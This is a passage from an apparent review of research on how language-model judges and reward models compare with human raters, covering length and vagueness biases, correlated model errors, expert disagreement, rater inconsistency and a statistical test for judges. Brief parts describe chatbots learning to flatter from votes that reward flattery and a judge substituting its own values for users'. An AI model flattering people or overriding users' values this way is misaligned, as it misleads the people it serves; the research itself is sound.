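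The raters also disagreed with one another. The 33.7% corresponds to 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority, and the raters were unanimous on only 14 of those 89. That count follows from the published agreement rate of 71.9%, which scores a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as two-thirds. The overall lean toward short answers is too large to be chance, but the majority on any one pair could easily have gone the other way with different raters, so no evaluator could match these majorities closely.

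The raters agreed more often about vagueness and were unanimous on 56 of 98 pairs. The rewriter replaced a few specific claims with many broad ones and was told to keep the two versions about equally long, so the test separates detail from length. The reward models preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half. For example, an answer on how researchers study clarifying questions could win by mentioning datasets, methods, applications and challenges without explaining any of them. However, the questions required specialist knowledge, so the three raters for vagueness were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing.

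Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between how much of a feature an answer had and whether it was preferred. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. These averages don't measure the effect of length alone, and people treated the features very differently. They preferred lists about as often as the reward models did but chose the jargon-filled answer in only 20.9% of pairs.

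The researchers then retrained the reward models on counterfactual pairs. They had GPT-4o add the unwanted feature to the losing answer in existing training pairs, then trained the models to prefer the original winner to the altered answer. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
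|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Nearly all the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. The retrained models chose the longer answer much less often, but there is no clear evidence that they agreed with people more about which long answers were too long. Training a model to prefer shorter answers in general doesn't teach it to distinguish a useful explanation from a padded one.

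### When people prefer the longer answer

People often prefer longer answers when nobody has rewritten the answers. Pasch found this among Chatbot Arena voters, and *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found it for spoken replies. Its human raters chose the longer reply 12.9 percentage points more often than the shorter one. When models judged, the gap was 17.3 points for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini therefore favored length less than people did, and chance could explain the differences between people and the other two models, although Du and colleagues describe the models as more biased toward length than people.

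These are raw figures, so the longer replies may have been better. *AudioJudge* (2025) makes a stricter comparison, using only pairs of spoken replies that were rated as ties and whose transcripts differed by at least five tokens (words or parts of words). Every audio judge still tended to prefer the longer reply. This suggests a preference for length itself, though a new group of people might also favor the longer replies if they had to break the same ties.

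The human results are compatible if people like what usually comes with length rather than length itself. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer often contains more of what people wanted, whereas the longer answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs mostly contained more words.

Some evaluators tend to choose shorter answers. Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was a model's attempt to expand the other without adding facts. The table shows how often each judge chose the longer answer minus how often it chose the shorter one, on a scale from −1 to 1.

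| Judge | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

Claude's preference for concision amounts to six pairs out of 50 and disappeared when the prompt asked for reasoning, so it may be chance. Also, in 16 pairs the attempt to expand the answer made it shorter, so the longer answer wasn't always the padded one. Still, the judges differ enough that a developer can't assume which length a judge will prefer without testing it. All five could recognize a complete answer, preferring the full version in 88% to 100% of cases when Soumik cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length.

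Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025 and collected no human verdicts on length, so the scores show how the judges treated filler but not how much the judges differed from people.

Reward models show the clearest reversal. Fein and colleagues tested them on grade-school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, a concise version of about 171 words and a wordy version of about 477. The older OpenAssistant model did no better than chance with the concise version but usually picked the wordy one over the wrong answer. Several newer models did the opposite and chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy, which is an error whatever readers think about length. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

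### Charts, pages and waiting time

Sun and colleagues had three recent judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, evaluate 500 of the pairs that DSArena users had voted on. Each judge agreed with the users on about two-thirds of the pairs. The table shows how often people and the judges, on average, picked the report with each property.

| Property | People | Judges |
|---|---|---|
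| More charts | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| More tool calls by the agent | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

People and judges differed by only 2.9 points on word count, so their disagreement here was mainly about visual features. Both usually picked the slower run, but people picked the quicker one more often than judges did. This may be partly because users, unlike judges, have to wait for a report.

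Across all 2,038 votes, people picked the report with more pages only 50.4% of the time and the one with more charts 57.2%. A random sample of 500 would almost never differ from the full set by as much as 18 points, so the gaps for charts and pages may not hold for DSArena as a whole.

In 37 of the pairs, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better charts. They preferred the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, while people preferred it 40.5% of the time. Because the judges themselves decided which report was more correct, their record may look better than it would if an outside expert had decided.

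Evidence on formatting is also mixed. Soumik showed judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown, the markup for headings, bullets and bold type. On 30 pairs, four of the five judges preferred markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers, one of them Soumik, preferred it 57% of the time. The two readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues used more raters and found that people liked lists about as much as reward models did. It is therefore unclear how much evaluators overvalue formatting.

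### Two lines or a full explanation

A cook who needs three-quarters of a cup of oil and has only an eighth-cup scoop might ask how to divide 3/4 by 1/8. So might a student with a test tomorrow. Answer B gives the rule in two lines. Answer A gives the same rule and explains that an eighth fits into one whole eight times, so it fits into three-quarters of a whole six times. It ends with a check (6 × 1/8 = 3/4) and a second problem to try.

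Both answers are correct. Answer A is more detailed and longer, so d is +1 for both detail and length in the axis-weight formula. Suppose cooks like this one have a weight of 0.3 on detail and −0.9 on length, while students have 1.0 and −0.2. The totals are −0.6 for the cooks and 0.8 for the students, so 35% of the cooks and 69% of the students would prefer A.

If half the people asking are cooks and half are students, a judge that always picks A agrees with 52% of them, and one that always picks B agrees with 48%. If the judge were given each asker's group, it could pick B for the cooks and A for the students, and would agree with 67%. Changing how much weight the judge gives to length could not produce this result, because both groups sent the same question.

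The cook has a reason beyond impatience. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) points out that readers have to filter a long answer for the part they need, which takes mental effort even when everything in it is true. The student has better reason to want A, but not because it is long. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), concrete elaboration from an AI tutor went with better understanding on the student's next turn, even after accounting for length, while longer replies went with worse understanding and more renewed confusion. The study didn't vary length experimentally, so the tutor may have written more for students who were already struggling.

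A third answer would test the judge better. Answer C repeats A's explanation but opens with a paragraph on the importance of fractions and closes by restating the rule. These additions give neither reader anything they need. A judge might prefer A to B because A suits the student, but if it also prefers C to A, it is rewarding padding.

The request can also determine which answer is better. If the cook had written "quick, I'm in the middle of cooking", a judge that still picked A would have missed part of the question.

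## Whether stronger evaluators agree more with people

A judge that overlooks "quick, I'm in the middle of cooking" has misread the request, and a more capable model would be less likely to make that mistake. It is therefore tempting to expect judges to agree with people more as models improve. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Stronger models read answers more accurately.
2. Judges disagree with people because they misread answers.
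3. So stronger models will agree with people more.

A "stronger" evaluator is a model that does better on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Stronger evaluators read answers more accurately on many factual tasks. Some disagreements with people come from misreading, but others occur when the evaluator and the person read two answers the same way and weigh them differently.

### Marking factual answers

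Larger judges tend to mark factual answers better. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers that 39 models gave to hard exam questions. The judges had no answer key. The researchers estimated how much each judge's marks depended on a model's true accuracy and how much on its similarity to the judge. For Qwen2.5, the coefficient on accuracy rose from 0.51 for the 7-billion-parameter judge to 1.04 for the 72-billion-parameter judge. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 0.53 at 8 billion to 0.92 at 70 billion.

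Larger judges also showed less favoritism toward models similar to themselves. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation between a judge's scores and a model's similarity to it fell from 0.60 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.65 to 0.45 for Llama 3.1.

In EMBER, hedges disrupted Llama-3-70B's judgments much less than Llama-3-8B's, although GPT-4o did worse than the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Larger judges also weren't consistently more robust in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's apology test. Still, all these tasks have a correct verdict, so judges with better comprehension and more knowledge should usually agree more with people who reach that verdict.

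### When better reading doesn't help

In a small comparison by Cao and colleagues, people and models nearly always interpreted the answers the same way but often chose different answers as better. If that pattern holds more widely, a stronger model would have few misreadings to correct.

A judge that is better at noticing what an answer contains can agree with people less. Suppose people give directness a weight of 0.8 and qualification a weight of 0.3, so most of them prefer a direct answer to a heavily qualified one. A judge's weights are 0.4 and 0.9. If it is too weak to notice the caveats, it detects only that one answer is more direct and picks that answer, as people do. A stronger judge with the same weights notices the caveats and picks the qualified answer.

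A judge can also understand a text well but apply a different standard from people's. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with experts' verdicts. With the standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B passed every proposal that the experts considered sound, but it identified only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a stricter prompt, it identified 55.6% of the weak proposals and passed 74.4% of the sound ones. Its macro F1, a score out of 100 that averages performance on the two groups, rose from 26.6 to 58.7.

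Both tests used the same model, so much of the original disagreement came from its leniency rather than an inability to tell good proposals from bad. But even with the stricter prompt, it passed 44% of the weak proposals, and a stronger model might reject more of them.

### Changing someone's mind

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply persuasive awards it a "delta". The researchers matched 3,016 replies that had earned a delta with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. They told eight models to play the poster and decide whether each reply had changed their view.

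Half the replies had earned a delta, so random guessing would match the posters 50% of the time. The models matched them 54% to 59% of the time. Kappa with the posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, so every pair of models agreed more with each other than any model did with the posters.

GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, had the highest agreement with people, which gives a little support to the idea that stronger evaluators agree with people more. But its agreement was only about five percentage points higher than that of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

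The models made errors at similar rates but of different kinds. GLM-4.7 mostly erred by rejecting replies that had persuaded the poster, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly erred by accepting replies that hadn't. When the researchers asked for an outside observer's prediction instead, all eight models accepted fewer replies. Gemini's wrong acceptances fell from 37.6% of all judgments to 8.6%, and its wrong rejections rose from 8.0% to 38.2%. The replies were the same, so the prompt must have affected how readily the model accepted them.

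The low kappas are weak evidence about values. Chen and colleagues didn't have other people judge the same replies, so nobody knows how well a person would have done. A poster's decision depended on what they already knew and which other replies they had read, and the models had neither. That missing information could by itself make the models agree with one another more than with the posters. The models also had to act out one person's change of mind rather than choose the better answer.

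The study's analysis of what made replies persuasive is more informative. The researchers fitted separate formulas to the posters' and the models' decisions. An odds ratio above 1 means that a feature was associated with more persuasion, and one below 1 means less.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Words not in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
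| Inclusive words such as "we" | 1.03 | 0.90 |

Longer replies were more persuasive to both people and models. Definite wording was associated with persuasion in people but had no clear effect on models. The two groups differed most on new content, which was associated with more persuasion in people and less in models. Random noise in the posters' decisions could weaken an association but would be unlikely to reverse it, so this reversal is better evidence than the low kappas that people and models weigh replies differently. The formulas still describe only associations, and a reply with new words may also have contained a better argument.

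### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment that mixes factual predictions with priorities. Ten AI safety researchers rated 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Before the discussions, they agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance.

The benchmark therefore keeps 92 pairs with a clearer winner. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with these choices 77% of the time.

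Nineteen models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between roughly 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best of 19 guessers could easily score close to 60%, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't mean a model reverses the experts' preferences. Many pairs also share a proposal, which makes the scores even less certain. The benchmark therefore can't show whether newer models are getting better or worse, but none of these models came close to 77%, including those that are strong on other tests.

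There is some evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just guessing. Its score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, and from 46% to 58% when it rated one proposal at a time. It was the only one of five models to improve with more reasoning in both formats, so extra reasoning doesn't reliably bring a judge closer to experts.

One source of disagreement does look like a difference in priorities. Each proposal responded to a question about a research problem. The rubric told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well the proposal answered that question, but the models often did. Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score of 60%, it must have matched them on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

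When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The sample is small, but the result fits the explanation that the models gave too much weight to answering the question. A model can read both proposals correctly and still make this mistake.

Most of the experts' own disagreements didn't come from misreadings either. Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons raised in the paired discussions. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave. In another 21%, they differed over how much weight to give importance, tractability and novelty. The study doesn't include the same breakdown for disagreements between models and people.

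A low score on TASTE could therefore mean that a model has different priorities from the experts, or that it makes worse or better predictions about research than they do. The score doesn't show which, because it measures agreement with experts and not how the research turns out. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal for their individual ratings.

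### Whether models make the same mistakes

In the persuasion study, models agreed with one another more than with people. This could become more common as models grow more similar, since model judges would agree more with one another without agreeing more with people. The similarity would also make a panel of model judges less useful.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with a third if they had picked at random from the three wrong choices. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

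More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. A formula fitted to the first leaderboard predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies share 60% of their mistakes, rising to 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure called CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but the expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy as the real ones would give the same answer if they made their mistakes independently. Suppose two models each answer 90% of ten-choice questions correctly. By chance, both would be right 81% of the time and both would pick the same wrong answer about 0.1% of the time. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is about 0.47. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model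 gives to each choice.)

The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

Kim and colleagues also tested a task closer to a value judgment, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences between pairs of models. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and higher for more accurate models.

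This result is hard to interpret because both differences contain the same human rating. If the ratings of two models and a person were unrelated but varied equally, the two differences would still have a correlation of 0.5. As models make fewer errors of their own, quirks in the human rating account for more of the remaining differences, which also raises the correlation.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has a similar problem. It found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but a surprising event can make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that it cites for human forecasters come from earlier research.

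Newer models still share many errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 for 15 frontier models on two sets of questions. But similarity doesn't always rise with ability. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the error patterns of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while the models with the worst scores had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another.

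Two models can also make the same mistakes on exams but have different priorities as judges. For example, both might choose the wrong chemical formula, while one favors long answers and the other short ones. Cao and colleagues found that axis weights differed considerably between judges, even between two generations of Gemma. Exam results therefore can't show whether stronger judges are becoming more alike in how they treat caution or length.

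### Where an evaluator's priorities could come from

Preference data is the best-tested cause, at least for reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it directly by changing the training pairs and retraining the models, which then chose long and vague answers less often. Zhou and colleagues' evidence on hedging is weaker, because they found a mild dislike of hedges in the preference data but didn't retrain the reward model on data without it.

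These results may not hold for prompted judges. Training on preference data shapes how a chatbot writes its own answers, but the chatbot may or may not apply the same preferences when it grades others' answers.

Safety training could plausibly explain leniency toward ethical refusals, but Pasch's alignment-signaling hypothesis is still a conjecture. Li and colleagues' comparison of models before and after chatbot training gives a reason to doubt it. The relative weights barely changed in most cases, which suggests that much of the balance was already present after the models' initial training on text. However, those models date from 2024 or earlier, and few of the answers were harmful, so the comparison could easily have missed a change specific to refusals.

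Written principles are another possible cause. Some developers train models to follow a document that describes good behavior, such as when to refuse and how to express doubt. A model that learns not to overstate its own confidence might rate other models higher for doing the same. This is also conjecture. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on different principles, with everything else the same, and compare their axis weights.

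A judge could also inherit priorities through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The reward model in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* was deliberately trained on other models' scores. The other evidence is indirect. *Three Ceilings* (2026) describes an audit in which Kuai and colleagues attribute similar behavior across model families to shared training text, distillation and alignment training. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two.

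Distillation is hard to separate from other causes of similarity. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers partly to limit its influence, and the trend toward shared mistakes remained. The trend was stronger in instruction-trained models, which suggests that the later stages of training contribute but doesn't show which one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimated how differently pairs of models generate their answers. A kappa-type measure of shared failure fell from 0.167 in the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 in the most different fifth. These studies measure shared behavior and errors, so they can't show that a judge inherited its preference for caution or length.

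The models' focus on the question in TASTE may come from training them to follow instructions. Removing the question tested whether it influenced the verdicts, but not how the models learned to focus on it. To find out, a developer could save a copy of a model after each stage of training and have every copy judge the same pairs. If the weight on refusals changed only after safety training, that would be good evidence for Pasch's explanation. If the earliest copy already gave refusals that weight, the cause would have to be the original training text.

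## Which human judgment an evaluator should match

The studies so far compare evaluators with very different groups of people. TASTE used ten AI safety researchers, while Chatbot Arena used whoever visited the site. A human reference is the group of people researchers compare an evaluator with, together with the question those people answered.

Developers have at least five standards to choose from.

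| Standard | Best case for it | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| The user's immediate choice | Users know what they wanted, and a public site can collect millions of their choices | They often can't tell whether an answer is true, and they choose before acting on it |
| The majority of paid raters | Several people apply the same written guidelines, so one person's quirks count for less | The majority verdict hides reasonable minority views |
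| Domain experts | They catch errors that other people miss | They are few, they disagree, and they need different things from an answer than beginners do |
| People's considered judgment after seeing the consequences | People want answers that turn out well, not just answers that sound good | Nobody sees what the other answer would have led to, and luck affects the outcome |
| The developer's published policy | Anyone can read it, and it can protect people other than the user | The developer chose the rules, and they may permit both answers |

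### A question about Xanax and alcohol

Suppose someone writes, "I'm taking Xanax at a party tonight and I'll be drinking. How risky is that?" Answer A declines to discuss combining drugs. Answer B explains that Xanax and alcohol both slow breathing and that the combination can kill. It advises against mixing them, and says that anyone who does shouldn't be alone and that friends should call an ambulance if the person can't be woken.

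The user would probably pick B, since it answers the question and users penalize ethical refusals heavily.

Paid raters' verdicts depend on their guidelines. If raters have to choose the more helpful answer, most would probably pick B. If they have to choose the less harmful one, some might pick A because B gives advice to someone who may mix the drugs anyway. Others might pick B because its warning could save a life.

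A pharmacist would check B's claims and probably prefer B if they were right. *Lived Experience Not Found* (2024) similarly compared the harm-reduction advice in models' answers with advice from health experts, for questions about bad reactions to psychiatric medication. An addiction specialist might first want to know who was asking. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) includes an example in which the user has a drug addiction and the model declines to compare the effects of illegal drugs because the comparison could encourage use.

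Considered judgment would favor B if the person was going to drink anyway and the warning led them to skip the pill. It might favor A if the person took B's precautions as permission. *RLHS* (2025) offers a way to apply this standard without exposing anyone to real harm. A model simulates what people would do after each answer and what would follow, and evaluators see the simulated outcome before they give feedback. Training on this feedback brought models closer to what users needed. But the verdict on A depends on whether a refusal would have deterred this person, and a simulation can be wrong about that.

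The policy standard is the least decisive here. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a dataset for building safety filters, reproduces a policy under which a model may explain what a drug does but should not "encourage or assist" its use. The policy clearly allows B's explanation. B's advice not to be alone is harder to classify, because it could count as assisting drug use or as preventing a death. A breaks no rule, so if B passes too, the policy gives no reason to prefer either answer.

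The verdicts therefore differ over B's last piece of advice and over what the person would do after a refusal. A judge has to make an assumption about the second, because neither answer contains that information. A better refusal would also reduce the disagreement. *PsychoSafe* (2026) treats refusing as a way to support the user, and its refusals about substance use are meant to draw attention to the consequences and encourage safer action. A reply that declined to discuss doses but still gave the warning about breathing would be acceptable under most of the five standards.

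### Raters who disagree for good reasons

A majority vote makes most sense if the outvoted raters have made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two public preference datasets and found that the outvoted raters usually hadn't made one. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and they were split on 39% of the pairs, not counting those where everyone's preference was slight. In HelpSteer2, which had three to five raters per pair, the raters were split on 24%.

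The researchers classified the causes of a sample of these splits, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref splits and 44% of the HelpSteer2 splits. In one pair, the answers to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Vague requests played a part in 20% and 22% of the splits, respectively, and errors in an answer in only 14% and 24%. In MultiPref, 20% of the splits involved two answers that both refused the request but in different ways.

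A judge should call more ties when raters are split, but the one that Zhang and colleagues tested didn't. In MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where people were split and 73.1% of the pairs where they agreed on a winner. When people were split between an answer that complied and one that refused, it chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. This is consistent with Pasch's finding that judges are lenient toward ethical refusals, because his judges also preferred ordinary answers, only less strongly than users did.

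Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict how much people would disagree. Instead of one number, the model gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which represents the spread of opinion. It then flags a pair as divisive when this quantity is small:

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

The constant λ sets how much the spread counts. On MultiPref, given one pair of answers that people split on and one that they agreed on, the model would rank the split pair as more divisive 61.5% of the time. Chance is 50%, and ordinary reward models scored between 40% and 49%. The model identified the preferred answer about as well as they did, but it would still miss many divisive pairs.

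### Experts split too

Experts are the obvious choice when raters lack knowledge, but they don't always agree. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* (2026) compared having a model analyze a collection of documents in a single request with having it follow a series of structured steps, which included identifying hidden assumptions and looking for what the documents left out. The 758 documents covered machine learning, hand surgery and defense policy.

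Judge models consistently favored the structured version. Its advantage was 15.6% to 32.0% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 9.4% to 25.3% with GPT-5.2, and 7.6% to 26.9% with the open-weight model GLM-5. When judges from two model families picked the better analysis without scoring criteria, they chose the structured one 96.2% of the time.

In a blind comparison, two of four experts preferred the single-request version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts, one preferred the structured version for its deeper inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. The judges gave the structured version its highest marks for making assumptions explicit, but the experts who disliked it thought those assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

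Four people across three fields are far too few to show what experts prefer. The result does show that three model families can favor the same thing without specialists valuing it. Newcomers might value the obvious assumptions, which would make the judges a poor match for a surgeon but a reasonable match for a medical student. The study included no newcomers, so it didn't test this.

### How stable human verdicts are

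All these comparisons assume that people would give roughly the same verdict if asked again. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often untrue. It draws on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse thought these people had no opinion to report. Other research shows that people can form a preference on the spot that depends on how the question is worded.

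Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both problems in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases. For example, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100. In 14 other cases, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model both an 87 and a 54, and may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other.

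PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful requests are. One rater gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

The more inconsistent half of the raters judged requests less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. A judge that looks too cautious compared with all the raters might therefore match the consistent ones.

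The 18.6% figure doesn't show that the original verdicts were wrong, because some close majorities would flip whichever raters the researchers removed. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of careful judgment, since someone who rates almost everything 95 will look consistent. That could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way produces better reward models.

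The best evidence on users' immediate choices comes from HUMAINE, run by Prolific, which recruits people for online studies. Participants talk to two unnamed models about whatever they like and then compare them. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 votes with a clear winner, cast for 51 models up to June 2026. Prolific tried to predict each winner from the conversation, using features such as length, hedging, flattery and quality scores from a language model. Accuracy peaked at about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Having a judge model read both conversations, along with the participant's past reasoning, changed accuracy by about a point.

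If 66% is a real ceiling, a judge that matches about two-thirds of users' choices, as Sun and colleagues' judges did on DSArena, is already doing as well as it can. But Prolific acknowledges that it can't tell whether the rest of the variation is random or reflects something its features don't capture, such as whether an answer suited the person's situation. To find out, it would need to ask the same people to judge the same conversations again, which it hasn't done yet.

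Raters have some stable habits. Age, country, education and ethnicity explained only about 1% of how HUMAINE participants judged. Participants' past votes helped predict whether they would pick a winner or call a tie, but not which model they would pick. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar habit among 32 trained annotators. Those who often chose "neutral" when judging helpfulness also tended to do so when judging harmlessness (correlation 0.73, though only ten people did both tasks). Showing a model a few of a person's earlier judgments improved its predictions of that person's verdicts by up to 9.9 points. Unlike Prolific's 66%, that figure counts neutral verdicts, so part of the gain may come from predicting when someone will choose "neutral".

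### Copying people or correcting them

One view is that an evaluator should match human judgment, including its faults. Language models now do evaluation that human raters used to do, and a developer who accepts a model's verdict over people's has replaced the human standard with the model's. The developer may not notice, because developers use models to avoid collecting the human verdicts that would show the difference.

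The opposing view is that an evaluator that copies people also copies their mistakes. Chatbot Arena's visitors penalized severe errors less than GPT-4-Turbo did, possibly because they didn't notice the errors. In HUMAINE, an answer one standard deviation more flattering than its rival had 1.33 times the odds of winning, or 1.12 times after Prolific controlled for the models' overall strength. Chatbots trained with a reward model that matched these votes would learn to flatter.

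The HUMAINE votes also give some support to trusting users. Answers that were more effective, and didn't rely on length or flattery, won about 2.5 times as often as less effective answers that were longer or more flattering. But a language model scored the answers for effectiveness and flattery, so this evidence relies on a model's judgment of what is good.

Whether a judge should overrule people depends on whether evidence could show that it was right. Suppose answer B had said that a small dose of Xanax is safe with alcohol. The user might still prefer B, but a judge that marked it down would be correcting a mistake that a pharmacist could confirm. If B is accurate and the judge prefers A because it disapproves of party drugs, no drug reference can show which answer is better, and the judge is replacing the user's values with its own. The case for correcting people is therefore strong on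 facts and on whether an expression of doubt was justified, but weak on length and most refusals, where the developer needs to choose whose preferences count and state that choice.

A developer could also show people the judge's reasons and see whether they change their minds. Some raters in the MT-Bench study were willing to change their judgments after seeing the reasons. Persuasive reasons can be wrong, so a change of mind is better evidence if people can check the judge's claims themselves.

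### The alternative annotator test

Once a developer has chosen a group of people, it still has to decide whether a judge matches them well enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this. It compares how well a judge represents a group of annotators with how well one of the group's own members does. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

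1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana.
2. For each item, measure how well the judge agrees with the remaining annotators, and how well Ana does.
3. Calculate f, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as Ana, and h, the share on which Ana does at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both.
4. Test whether f is greater than h − ε by more than chance would explain. Here ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
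5. Repeat this for every annotator. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose Ana prefers the refusal in the Xanax example, while Ben, Cy and the judge prefer the frank answer. When Ana is left out, the judge agrees with both remaining annotators and she agrees with neither, so the item counts for the judge. When Ben is left out, he and the judge each agree with Cy but not with Ana, so the item is a tie.

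Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. If f is 0.80 and h is 0.85 for an expert, f needs to beat only 0.65, which is h minus ε. A judge that passes is therefore good enough for the price, but it may be slightly worse than the person it replaces.

The test can still be demanding. With a plain prompt, none of the six models tested passed on the MT-Bench data, even though agreement on MT-Bench had done much to establish models as judges. The best, GPT-4o, matched the majority on 68% of items. The sample was small, with about 82 items per annotator, which makes passing harder. The models date from 2024, so the results are historical.

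The test takes the annotators' collective verdict as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between categories, a judge that always predicts the majority vote gets a perfect score. If Ana, Ben and Cy all miss a dangerous error in an answer, a judge that catches it loses to each of them on that item, while a judge that also misses it does not. The test therefore can't be used to decide whether a judge should correct people. Careless annotators can also make the test easier to pass, so the researchers ask users to report how well the annotators agree. They offer variants that compare the judge with a single trusted expert or give some annotators more weight, but the developer still has to decide whom to trust.

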